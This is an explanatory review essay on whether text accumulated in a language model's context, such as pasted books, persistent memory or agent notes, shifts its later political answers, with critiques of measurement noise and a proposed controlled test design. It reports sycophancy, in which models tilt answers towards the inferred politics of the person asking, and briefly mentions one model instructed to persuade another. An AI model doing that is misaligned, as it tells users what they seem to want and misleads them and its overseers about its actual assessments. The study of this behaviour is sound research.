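# Belief drift in large language models: does earlier exposure in the context change later political answers?

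## What the question is and what a model's political position means

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word should come next. People use such models to summarise news, explain policies and do research, and many researchers have tested where the models' answers fall politically. Most of these tests assume that a model has a fixed position that a questionnaire can measure. Belief drift is the possibility that this position changes during use, so that a model answers a political question differently because of text it processed earlier, even though nobody was trying to change its answer.

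Suppose a user asks a model to choose between supporting and opposing stricter gun control laws, and the model chooses support. The user then pastes in Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, a long history of conservative thought, and asks for a summary. After the summary, without any argument about guns, the user asks the gun control question again in the same words. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure with 51 policy questions and 14 political texts in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, and reported that some answers changed the second time.

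### How earlier text reaches a later answer

A model's context is all the text it receives as input when it answers, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, pasted documents, search results, and notes from earlier sessions. The model uses the whole context to compute its probabilities for the next word, while its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same. Geng and colleagues write the answer before reading as a draw from p(y | x, ∅) and the answer after reading as a draw from p(y | x, c), where x is the question, y is the answer, and c is the text added in between. Only the input to the function changes. The answer can therefore flip without the model learning anything lasting, because Kirk's pages can make "oppose" a more likely continuation than it was before.

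Earlier text in the context almost certainly affects later political answers to some degree, for reasons that have little to do with politics. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a false statement preceded a factual question, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, fell from 79.4% to 22.4%. True statements also lowered accuracy, though by less, and the model's own earlier answer lowered it somewhat. The open questions for political answers are how large the effect is and whether it shifts them in a consistent direction.

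A new session starts without the earlier context, so the book is gone and the gun control question goes to the same model as before. Persistent memory and research agents weaken this reset. Persistent memory stores information from earlier sessions and inserts it into the context of later ones, possibly long after the user has forgotten it. A research agent is a model that searches for sources, reads them and summarises them over many steps, and its notes from each step stay in the context for the next. The user does not choose the exact text that either one adds to the context.

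Exposure means text that enters the context through ordinary use of this sort. It doesn't include persuasion, which Geng and colleagues tested separately. They instructed a second model to change the first one's opinion and gave it ten rounds of conversation to do so. Exposure also doesn't include hidden instructions, where an attacker plants a command in a web page or file and the model carries it out as though the user had given it.

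Further training is a bigger departure because it changes the model's weights, which stay fixed in a reading experiment. Its effect therefore appears in every new session, with nothing in the context to cause it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) trained models further on 500 survey questions, using synthetic feedback built from the answers of Democrats and Republicans, and then tested them on 160 other questions. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) also studies further training, and measures shifts against the same model before training.

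Putting text in a model's context is easy to confuse with training the model. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Jiayi Geng, the first author of the reading study, used the word "trained" to describe giving Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy. The same article later says, correctly, that drift can arise without any parameter updates. The researchers put the texts in the prompt, so Grok-4 was unchanged in other conversations.

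A shift is any difference between a model's answers to the same question before and after exposure. Drift is a shift that nobody tried to cause and that builds up as context accumulates. Repeating a question once after the model reads a book can show a shift, but to show drift, researchers have to measure the difference at several points and find that it grows. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a gradual change in which the interaction history shapes the output more and the current message shapes it less, while the user may feel that the system is improving.

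Papers use "drift" in different senses. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for changes of opinion in conversation, applies the term to changes under conversational pressure, which is closer to persuasion. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, uses "temporal drift" for changes in models' positions over time, which is unrelated to context. That paper finds no such drift, as six of the 12 pairs moved in one direction and six in the other.

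### Getting a position out of a model

A stated belief is the position a model gives when asked for it directly. The term does not imply an inner conviction, and Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, deny that a model holds beliefs or opinions at all. Researchers see only the model's output, and the form of the question strongly affects it.

A forced-choice question requires the model to pick one of two statements, or one point on a short scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, works this way, and so does the gun control question above. The results are easy to count, but a model with no clear leaning must still pick an answer, and a small change in its probabilities can switch that answer and be recorded as a complete reversal.

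An agreement scale from 0 to 100 registers smaller movements than a forced choice does. Geng and colleagues used a scale on which 0 means full agreement with the opposing statement, 50 means neutrality, and 100 means full agreement with the supporting statement. They subtract the first score from the second and set the sign so that a positive number means movement against the starting position. A model that goes from 80 to 60 on gun control scores +20, and so does a model that goes from 20 to 40. If forced choices followed the scale, neither move would register, since the first model still supports gun control and the second still opposes it. A move from 52 to 48 would change the choice but shift the score by only 4 points. Because the sign is relative to the starting position, readers need the starting score to know whether a model moved to the left or to the right.

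Open-ended questions let the model answer in its own words, and a person or a second model then classifies the text. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), an instruction-trained model completed 84 open-ended sentence stems and produced balanced, many-sided text every time. The paper therefore argues that forced-choice questions, which rule out balanced answers, can't distinguish a model with a liberal bias from one whose default picks happen to correlate with liberal positions. However, the results of open-ended questions depend on how the person or second model classifies the text.

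A behaviour measure infers a model's political position from a choice or a tool call (a command by which a model operates other software), rather than by asking for its opinion. In one scenario from Geng and colleagues, the model works at a border checkpoint, where it can list the applicants, inspect their papers and record a decision. The model refused entry to a French business traveller whose documents were missing, and a second model, acting as judge, scored this as support for stricter immigration controls. That inference is weak, because a clerk with no view on immigration would also turn away a traveller without papers. Behaviour measures are still worth having, since agents act as well as talk, but they need scenarios in which following the rules and taking a side would lead to different actions.

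### Where models start

Most models score left of centre on political questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three instruments to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all six leaned left on all three. On 1,540 items from Pew Research Center surveys, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 57 to 63% of the time, rising to 70 to 77% on the 500 items that divide the parties most. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, ran the Political Compass Test on eight open models in 14 languages, sampling 300 variations of the set-up, and found most of the models libertarian-left on average. They caution that random guessing also produces scores near zero, so such a score may come from a moderate model or from one that barely responds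 to the content.

Grok is the disputed case. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that places it with the left-leaning majority of models and another in which it is the only right-leaning model of eight.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) attributes models' left lean to the training that makes them harmless and honest, arguing that avoiding harm and deferring to scientific consensus are closer to left-wing than to right-wing politics. Hagendorff concedes that many studies of the lean have poor methods but finds their number convincing anyway. Their number is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies didn't share so much of their format.

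In Barmettler's comparison, the models' measured political position changed with the format. On a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, 66 models were to the left of the average member of parliament. Eight flagship models then voted on 48 real federal referenda after being given the government's summary of each, and mostly agreed best with parties of the centre and centre-right. These eight had been 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but were 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referenda. As Barmettler says, reducing the answer options from four to two accounts for some of that gap, but it doesn't account for the change of direction. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 referenda, at about the same rate for progressive and conservative proposals, which looks more like a tendency to reject change than like ideology.

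Open-ended tests are just as sensitive to how they are set up. The Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and allowed 30 words per answer. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 7% of the time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, lowered GPT-5.5's figure to 62.0% by lifting the word limit, to 34.0% by also dropping the other style instructions, and to 15.8% by leaving out questions about fringe positions. Of that last set of answers, 67.4% were still judged at least somewhat left of centre overall, most of them moderately. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used writing tasks on 107 Swedish election issues and found that GPT was mostly neutral on 77 of them, while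 Grok wrote mostly in favour of the proposition on 50. Those propositions may be left-wing or right-wing.

Anthropic says it trains its Claude models to analyze opposing political views with equal depth and quality. It later reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 on its own test of this. A model could score well on this test and still pick the left-wing option whenever it has to choose one.

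A model's starting position limits how far its answers can move in each direction. GPT-5 began the reading experiment with conservative answers to 11 of the 51 questions (21.6%), so 40 answers could move right and only 11 could move left. A larger shift after reading Kirk than after reading Marx is therefore weak evidence that conservative books influence the model more. Random changes would also shift the answers to the right overall. If one answer in ten flipped at random, four would move right and about one would move left, a net shift of about 6 points to the right even if the books had no influence.

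The data from Törnberg and Schimmel fit this. The share of answers closer to Democrats rose from 70–77% to 85–93% when the person asking claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and fell to 14–43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican. Using the middle of each range, the shift to the right is about three times the shift to the left in percentage points, but each is around 60% of how far the share could have moved in that direction. On the paper's own distance measure, the shift to the right is about eight times as large, so the limited room to move left may not explain all of the imbalance.

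A difference between the first and second answers on gun control could mean several things. Geng and colleagues hold that exposure really does change a model's stances, both in what it states and in what it does. A more sceptical view, which the results of Debevc and colleagues support, is that much of the measured shift comes from unstable answers, which also change with the wording, the language and the answer format. The model may instead be responding to cues about what kind of text or user it is dealing with. Törnberg and Schimmel find this for sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answer to what the user seems to believe or want.

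Most of the papers that support the instability and cue views are not replies to Geng and colleagues. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026), for instance, studies how well models adapt their political answers to context that a user supplies on purpose. Applying its results to a model that has just summarised a book requires an inference.

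## The case that much of the shift is unstable measurement

A before-and-after comparison assumes that the model would have given the same answer twice if it had read nothing in between. Critics of political questionnaires for language models doubt this. If a model's forced choice on gun control often changes for reasons unrelated to politics, then some of the changes that Geng and colleagues counted after a model read Kirk or Marx would have happened anyway, and the count does not show how many.

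Two mechanisms could produce such changes. A model usually draws its answer at random from its probabilities, so an identical prompt can produce "support" now and "oppose" a minute later. Politically irrelevant differences in the prompt, such as a synonym in the question, can also change those probabilities. Asking the question many times with no text before it measures the variation from random draws, but not the effect of adding 80,000 words on an unrelated subject.

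### Answers that change with the wording

The best-known statement of this doubt, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), predates the reading study. The researchers reviewed 12 papers that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to force a choice, and only three checked whether the results held up in any way other than repeating the same prompt. The researchers then tested ten models at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word, so any change in an answer had to come from the prompt.

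Without an instruction to pick an option, four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one about a quarter of the time. The wording of the instruction also affected compliance. Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to choose, but mostly stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose.

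Röttger and colleagues also tested ten paraphrases of the question that introduced each proposition. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt used the word "thoughts", but disagreed when it used "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 propositions, and those of Mistral 7B, a small open model, did so on 14. For each model, two of the paraphrases produced overall scores further apart than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's on the same chart. Both models still scored in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart under every paraphrase.

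When the two models wrote a blog post or an opinion piece instead of picking an option, their majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and no answer changed the other way. About two thirds of the changes that affected the economic score were from left to right. The change of format therefore produced a shift with a consistent political direction, even though the models had read no political text beforehand, so the direction of a shift alone does not prove that a text has influenced a model.

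Those models are now old, and Röttger and colleagues expected later ones to be steadier. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 24 issues such as the Kashmir dispute and the ownership of Crimea. It used five kinds of prompt with three paraphrases each, and a temperature of 0.9, which leaves plenty of randomness in the answers. The model's stance held throughout in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral 7B on 19.

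Some of those prompts contained counterarguments or used another language, so the changes are not all noise. The plain direct questions give a cleaner figure. In 42 of the 216 combinations of model and topic in the paper's table, about a fifth, at least one of three paraphrases brought out the opposing stance. This varied widely by topic, with eight of the nine models giving opposing stances on Kashmir and none on equal rights for women.

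*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared opinion questions with factual ones in four families of open models at temperature zero. Its consistency score, the share of prompt versions that produce a model's most common answer to an item, averaged 0.787 on opinion items and 0.849 on factual ones. On opinion items, the score was 0.933 when words were replaced with near-synonyms and 0.888 when questions were paraphrased, but 0.328 when the answer options were reordered.

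That last figure, 0.328, is too low to be random noise. A model choosing at random among four options, over four orderings, would average about 0.53 because some of its answers would match by chance. The lower score suggests something systematic, such as a habit of picking the same position in the list regardless of which statement is there. It may also be partly an artefact of scoring. Kamal and colleagues describe tracking the correct answer through the reordering where one exists, but opinion items have no correct answer to track.

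If replacing one word with a synonym can reverse a model's answer, reading a long book with no politics in it might reverse some answers too. But rewording doesn't directly explain the reading results, because Geng and colleagues repeated the same question after the reading.

### Answers that change on their own

The noise floor is the share of answers that change when someone asks the same question again. Suppose a model answers "support" with probability p and "oppose" otherwise. Two independent answers differ when one is "support" and the other is "oppose". Each order has probability p(1 − p), so the chance of a change is 2p(1 − p). That is 2% for an answer the model gives 99% of the time, 18% at 90%, 32% at 80%, and 50% when the model is evenly split.

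Even a few unsettled questions can produce a noticeable number of changed answers without any exposure. Suppose that in the reading study, 40 of the 51 policy answers never vary, while the model gives its usual answer to each of the other 11 questions 80% of the time. Each of those 11 answers then has a 0.32 chance of differing between two askings, so on average 11 × 0.32 = 3.5 answers will change, or 6.9% of the 51. A single before-and-after comparison would typically show two to five changes.

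*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) measured a much higher rate of change. It gave 50 models three personality items twice with identical prompts, and the two responses matched in only 70.5% of pairs. Those items use rating scales, where moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a change, so answers to a two-option question should match more often. The noise floor of the 51 policy questions is unknown.

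Randomness of this kind can look exactly like a change of opinion. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had models play the respondents of an American survey in which real people answered the same items twice, ten days apart. Common ways of making simulated respondents more varied, such as raising the temperature, lowered their test-retest reliability on one model to between 33% and 59% of the human level. A two-round simulated survey would then show about twice as much opinion change as the real one, even though nothing had happened to the simulated respondents between rounds.

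Averages are far more stable than single answers because random errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave the same 30 simulated respondents a survey 20 times per model. Reliability, measured as the share of variance that comes from stable differences between respondents, ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, and 23 of 31 models matched or exceeded the human reference of 0.78. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that whole-model scores correlated at 0.965 or higher between runs. Even in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, where nearly three in ten single answers changed, averages over 35 repeated items correlated at 0.915.

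*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using the Political Compass Test, a forced-choice test, by citing earlier work in which models leaned the same way on many different instruments. The paper concedes that its results describe models' positions on that test, not their unconstrained political reasoning.

The instability objection therefore applies most strongly to gross shift, which counts every changed answer. Net shift is less affected, because changes to the left and to the right balance out on average when the same questions are simply asked again. It still varies by chance, and in the example with 11 unsettled answers, the net figure from a single pass would have a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points.

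### The reading study under this criticism

Geng and colleagues don't describe a control in which models read neutral text, or a repeated baseline. They report using three random seeds for each pair of models in the persuasion tests, but don't report the number of seeds for the reading tests. They say a fuller assessment would need more seeds, among other things.

One unusual first answer may also have been counted as many shifts. GPT-5's starting share of conservative forced choices is 21.6% for both the seven conservative and the seven progressive texts. It is also 21.6% in a separate test in which the models researched the same works on the web instead of reading them, which suggests that every comparison used the same set of first answers. If the model answers "support" to a question 80% of the time, its first answer will be "oppose" 20% of the time. When that happens, about 80% of its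 later answers to that question will register as changes, whichever book it has read.

The paper reports a significance test for each of four models. The researchers took the share of answers that shifted after each of the 14 texts and tested whether the average share was above zero. All four models passed. But if the share counts changes in either direction, it can't be negative, and any noise lifts its average above zero. The imaginary model with 11 unsettled answers, asked again 14 times with nothing to read, would pass the same test with a t-value of about 8.5, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5 and 4.9 for Grok 4. A test of whether reading shifts answers would have to compare the shares with a measured noise floor.

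It is unclear which data the table of these tests uses. A note to the table gives the shares as proportions "out of 39", although the survey had 51 questions. Most of the study's behaviour results are multiples of 1/39, so 39 may be the number of behaviour scenarios, but the table's averages do not match the results for behaviour, forced choices or agreement. The averages do correspond to 29, 83, 49 and 145 shifted answers out of 546 for the four models, and these counts reproduce the paper's chi-square value of 117.77 for "shifted" against "no shift". The test therefore probably counted every change regardless of direction, but it is still uncertain which measure the changes came from. The chi-square result shows only that the four models changed answers at different rates, which would also happen if they had different noise floors.

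The paper's overall figures for the share of answers that changed after reading contain a smaller discrepancy. Geng and colleagues give 13.5% for GPT-5, but its results for the 14 individual texts average 10.4%. The overall figures for Claude, Gemini and Grok match the averages of their results for individual texts.

GPT-5's net shift also doesn't distinguish political influence from unstable answers. After the conservative works, 15.1% of its forced choices changed on average. Suppose that reading any long text makes all 51 answers equally likely to flip. Because most of GPT-5's answers started on the left, random flips at that rate would produce a net shift of 8.6 points to the right. Geng and colleagues report a net shift of 7.2 points, which is no more than random flips could have produced.

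### What noise does not explain

The same calculation does not explain the results for the progressive works. Random flips would again push answers to the right, but GPT-5 and Grok 4 both moved left. GPT-5 moved 1.4 points, which is small enough to be chance, while Grok 4 moved 15.2 points, too large a shift to be chance. About 20% of Grok 4's forced choices changed after these works, so on average roughly nine answers moved left and one moved right.

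Grok 4's agreement scores seem to contradict this. On the scale from 0 to 100, its average change after the seven progressive works was −0.2 points, and no single work moved it by more than 1.2. Random switches on evenly balanced questions could well have left the average score unchanged, but they would not have gone nine to one in the same direction. A slight push on finely balanced questions fits both results better. If nine answers moved from 52 to 48, nine forced choices would change, but the average would move by only 0.7 points.

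The average could also mask larger movements. Since the sign of a score depends on the starting position, leftward moves from conservative and progressive answers could cancel, though they would have to do so almost exactly for all seven works. The two formats may also give different results, as they did for Röttger and colleagues, because the forced choice and the scale are separate questions. The agreement scores for individual questions would show which explanation is right.

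The shifts after the conservative works are much harder to attribute to noise. Grok 4's agreement scores moved by 37.4 points on average after these works, ranging from 10.4 points for Machiavelli's *The Prince* to 56.3 for *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative programme for government. Noise can raise this measure somewhat, because a score on a neutral question may land at 60 by chance, count as support, and fall back towards 50 the next time, which registers as movement away from the starting position. But such noise would also have raised the measured shifts after the progressive works, and those stayed near zero.

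The progressive works thus served as an unplanned control for Grok 4, since the summarising task and the questions were the same. The control is imperfect, because a progressive book may keep progressive answers stable when a neutral book would make them less so. Even so, anyone who attributes Grok 4's shift to instability alone has to explain why the instability appeared after Kirk and not after Marx.

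For GPT-5, different evidence rules out random sampling as the main cause. It changed only 1.7% of its forced choices after web research, so its answers are fairly steady when it is asked again, and that much noise can't produce the 15.1% seen after conservative books. The long text had some effect, but finding out whether its politics mattered would require a control.

### Subtracting the effect of length

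A neutral-text control gives the model non-political text of the same length, sets the same task, and then asks the same questions. Work on few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before a task, shows most clearly why the length should match. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, examined a common explanation that such examples sometimes make a model worse by distorting its internal state. Prompts with examples were five to eight times longer than prompts without them, so the length might have caused the distortion.

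To separate the two, Ovcharov recorded the internal numbers a model computes just before it gives its answer, with and without the examples, and measured how far apart they were. A second measurement replaced the examples with random tokens (the word pieces that models read) of the same total length. Subtraction then gives what the paper calls the content delta:

content delta = shift with examples − shift with random text

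The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 shifted by 0.319 with examples and 0.252 with random text, which leaves 0.067 for content. Length therefore accounted for 79% of the apparent effect. IBM's Granite 8B shifted by 0.610 with examples and 0.087 with random text, so length accounted for 14%. The abstract gives the share due to length as 40–79%, but the paper's table shows it as low as 11%, and below 40% for nine of the 12 models. The share varies too much between models to assume a value for Grok 4 or GPT-5 without measuring it.

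Random tokens would be a poor control for political reading. Ovcharov acknowledges that they differ from real examples in more than length, such as in word frequencies and grammar, and a model can't sensibly summarise them. A geology textbook, cut to the same number of tokens as Kirk's book, would be a closer match. Researchers could also shuffle the sentences of Kirk's book, which would keep its vocabulary but destroy its argument. Ovcharov proposes a similar check with shuffled examples.

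A neutral comparison can change how researchers interpret a result. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) let two copies of a model talk freely for 60 messages. They found that most models then responded more safely to harmful requests, especially after conversations that turned spiritual. They hesitate to attribute the improvement to the spiritual content, partly because a dialogue about arithmetic also reduced harmful responses from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

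Geng and colleagues ran one test of whether the books' content caused the shifts. They replaced up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey topic with a placeholder and repeated the comparison on ten topics. Grok 4's shift after conservative texts stayed between 83% and 90%, compared with 90% for the full text, and they attribute the shifts to the books' broader framing. But the masked books were still long and conservative, so the test can't separate the effect of their framing from that of their length, or the effect of their politics from that of the summarising task. DeepSeek-V3.1's results look more like noise, since its shift after progressive texts was 10%, 20%, 10% and 27.8% with 10, 50, 100 and 200 sentences masked, respectively.

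### A design for a sound test

A better test would establish a baseline by asking each of the 51 questions in, say, ten fresh sessions, rather than just once, and estimating how often the model gives each answer. Researchers would use two wordings of each question and both orders of the options, and keep these four versions the same in every condition, so that a preference for the first option isn't mistaken for a political change.

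The model would then read seven conservative, seven progressive and seven neutral texts of equal length, each in its own session and with the same instruction to summarise. The researchers would code every answer as left or right, rather than by its distance from where the model started, so that movements in one political direction add up instead of cancelling. They would report both gross and net shift, and add the agreement scale to show whether a changed choice reflects a large movement or a small step across the midpoint. Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that resemble actual use, so the model could also draft a voter guide after the reading, in addition to answering the questionnaire.

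The following results are invented to show the subtraction.

| What the model read | Answers changed (gross shift) | Net shift to the right, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, question asked again | 7% | 0 |
| Neutral texts | 12% | +3 |
| Conservative texts | 25% | +15 |
| Progressive texts | 15% | −4 |

Reading anything raises the gross shift from 7% to 12% and moves answers 3 points to the right, perhaps because most of them started on the left. Answers move 15 points to the right after conservative texts and 4 points to the left after progressive ones. Subtracting the control's 3-point rightward shift leaves effects of 12 points to the right and 7 points to the left. Conservative texts then seem less than twice as influential as progressive ones, instead of almost four times.

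Net shifts can be subtracted in this way because they are differences between average probabilities. Gross shifts need a correction because an answer that flips once by chance and once because of the text returns to its original value. If the background rate is n and the content flips answers independently at rate c, the observed rate is g = c + n − 2cn, so c = (g − n)/(1 − 2n). For the conservative texts, this gives (0.25 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.24), or about 17%, while plain subtraction gives 13%. The formula assumes that every question has the same background rate, which the evidence on paraphrases contradicts, so researchers would do better to apply it to each question separately.

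The statistical test should compare the shift after political texts with the shift after neutral texts, not with zero. It should also treat both the texts and the questions as samples, because otherwise the result might depend on one unusual book or a handful of unsettled questions. Answers to 51 questions after the same book are not 51 independent pieces of evidence.

All this takes many more answers than a single before-and-after comparison. Four versions of 51 questions, with ten repetitions and 22 conditions, require 44,880 answers for each model. With open models, researchers can read the probabilities of the answer options directly instead of sampling answers. Bang and colleagues did this and found that those options held more than 99% of the probability on average. One reading could then replace ten repetitions and reduce the total to 4,488. This works only if the model answers at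 once. In the example prompts that Geng and colleagues print for their conversation tests, the model must give a reason before its answer, and random variation in that reasoning can change the answer.

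## The case that models follow cues and do not change their beliefs

Suppose a researcher finds, in a properly controlled test, that conservative books move a model's answers to the right, while geology textbooks of the same length do not. The shift is real, but it doesn't show that the model has a new position on gun control. After 80,000 words of Kirk, the model may be producing the answer that fits a conservative document, or the answer that someone reading Kirk would probably like. In either case, the book acts as a cue, a feature of the context that indicates what kind of text should come next or who will read it. Similarly, a translator who has spent all day on a politician's speeches can finish the next sentence in the politician's style without agreeing with it.

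If models follow cues and do not change their beliefs, a few words that reveal a user's politics but contain no argument should shift a model's answers. A book in the context should also shift answers on subjects it doesn't cover.

### Earlier text as evidence

Language models pick up patterns from their context, which researchers call in-context learning. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat this as Bayesian updating, where evidence raises or lowers a prior probability. The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses "belief" for the probability a model gives to a hidden concept, such as a character whose answers it should continue. Its formula is:

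log o(c|x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here c is the concept, x is the context, and o is the odds that the concept applies, which is the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't. b is the starting log-odds, N is the number of examples in the context, and γ sets how much the examples count. The exponent α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. a·m is the effect of activation steering, in which researchers shift a model's internal numbers in a chosen direction. Reading a book involves no steering, so m is zero and the formula reduces to b + γN^(1−α).

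Suppose a model's log-odds of giving the conservative answer are −2 on one question, a probability of 12%, and −6 on another, a probability of 0.2%. In the simplest case, α is zero and each passage of a conservative book adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Four passages raise the first question to 0, or 50%, and the second only to −4, or 2%. Both log-odds rise by 2, but in a forced choice the first answer may now change, while the second almost never will.

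Diminishing returns widen this gap. The table compares the simplest case with one where the evidence grows with the square root of the number of passages (α = 0.5).

| Starting log-odds | Starting probability | Probability after four passages (α = 0) | Passages needed for 50% (α = 0) | Passages needed for 50% (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| −6 | 0.2% | 2% | 12 | 144 |

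Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, found a similar contrast after giving four older models arguments for or against the propositions of the Political Compass Test. The models' answers changed easily on whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation, but hardly changed on whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public. The starting log-odds could explain this, although Kaur did not measure them.

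Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B and two other small models. The context contained up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes or no as a character such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist would. Half of the in-character answers were "yes" and half were "no", so repeating one word would not have matched the character. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and at 0.97 with the number of examples needed before the character's answers became more likely than the opposite answers.

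The researchers fitted the formula's parameters to each character's data and held out only some of the steering strengths, so these correlations show that the curve has the right shape but not that the formula could predict the effect of a new book. The examples also showed the assistant answering in character, which is stronger evidence about how it should answer than a book that a user pastes in for a summary.

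The formula also doesn't specify what the concept c is. It produces the same curve whether c is "stricter gun control is a mistake", which would mean the model has moved towards a position, or "this is a conservative conversation", which would mean it has identified the kind of conversation it is in. The second reading would also explain why answers change on topics the text never mentions, since a model that infers a conservative speaker can predict that speaker's views on those topics too.

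Bianchi and colleagues tested whether models infer an ideology from a few examples. They gave models four example questions on subjects such as vaccine mandates, with either left-wing or right-wing answers, and then asked about other subjects. The examples clearly shifted the models' answers, especially on economic questions in larger and newer models. Telling a model in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to answer as a left-wing or right-wing consultant mostly had little effect, which is odd if models simply follow the most obvious cue. When the researchers reversed the test questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models shifted in unexpected directions, so some of the apparent inference about ideology depended on how the questions were phrased. In a later test that combined both phrasings, the newest models shifted in the expected direction.

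A cue may also take effect after only a few examples. In *AMEL* (2026), which was not specifically about politics, a model judged an item after a series of five to 50 earlier judgments, 90% of which had the same verdict. The resulting bias stayed about the same size regardless of the length of the series, as would be expected if the model had already recognised the pattern after five judgments.

### What the masking test removed

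If a book acts as one large cue, deleting its passages about gun control should barely change the model's answer on gun control. The masking test by Geng and colleagues is consistent with this. Grok 4's shift on conservative works was 90% with the full text and remained at least 83% when they removed up to 200 topic-relevant sentences.

The test was small. It used three conservative works, three progressive works and ten topics, so each figure for the conservative works probably comes from 30 answers. The difference between 83% and 90% would then be two answers. The rates are also far above the 27.2% that Geng and colleagues report for Grok 4 across the whole reading experiment. Either answers on these ten topics were unusually easy to shift or the test counted shifts differently.

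Geng and colleagues also tried the reverse, giving Grok 4 only the relevant sentences from each book. Ten sentences from the conservative works produced a shift of 76.7%, and fifty produced 90%. The researchers conclude that such extracts cause less change than the books, and that the shifts come from framing that accumulates over the full reading. Grok 4's results for the conservative works don't support the second conclusion, because ten sentences had most of the effect of an entire book.

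The relevant sentences were therefore enough to produce most of the shift, but the shift didn't depend on them. This would fit a conservative cue that runs through the whole book, with a small sample enough to change the answers. But there were no neutral extracts for comparison, so Grok 4's answers on these ten topics might also change after almost any text.

Even taken at face value, the test doesn't separate framing from information, because the masking removed specific information about each topic but left the general arguments in place. At 20 words a sentence, an 80,000-word book has about 4,000 sentences, so removing 200 leaves 95% of it. Kirk's general case for inherited institutions and against central planning has implications for many policies he never names. A human reader convinced by it might change several of the 51 answers without having read a line about those policies. Geng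 and colleagues acknowledge that they picked sentences by similarity of meaning, which is a crude guide to whether a sentence bears on an issue.

### Cues with little or no argument

Experiments with much shorter cues avoid this difficulty. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, use the term "ideological mimicry" for a shift towards whichever political position the interaction signals. Their dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They tested ten models, first with questions from national election surveys and then with three kinds of political signal.

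The first signal was vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" in one version of a question and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed its answer in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

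The second signal was a premise. For example, a question about immigration might open with its pressure on public services or its contribution to economic growth. The premise produced a larger average difference, 1.14 points.

In all 40 combinations of model, answer format and signal (vocabulary or premises), the average answer moved towards the side that the wording favoured. The shift remained statistically significant in 38 of them when the researchers allowed for answers on the same topic being related. This consistent direction is relevant to the instability objection, because the answers would move both ways if the models were merely sensitive to wording.

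However, vocabulary and premises are more than cues. Calling migrants "illegal" makes a claim about them, and a premise about economic growth is a reason for a policy. In the multiple-choice version, the opposing premises were separate statements, so a model could agree with both without contradicting itself.

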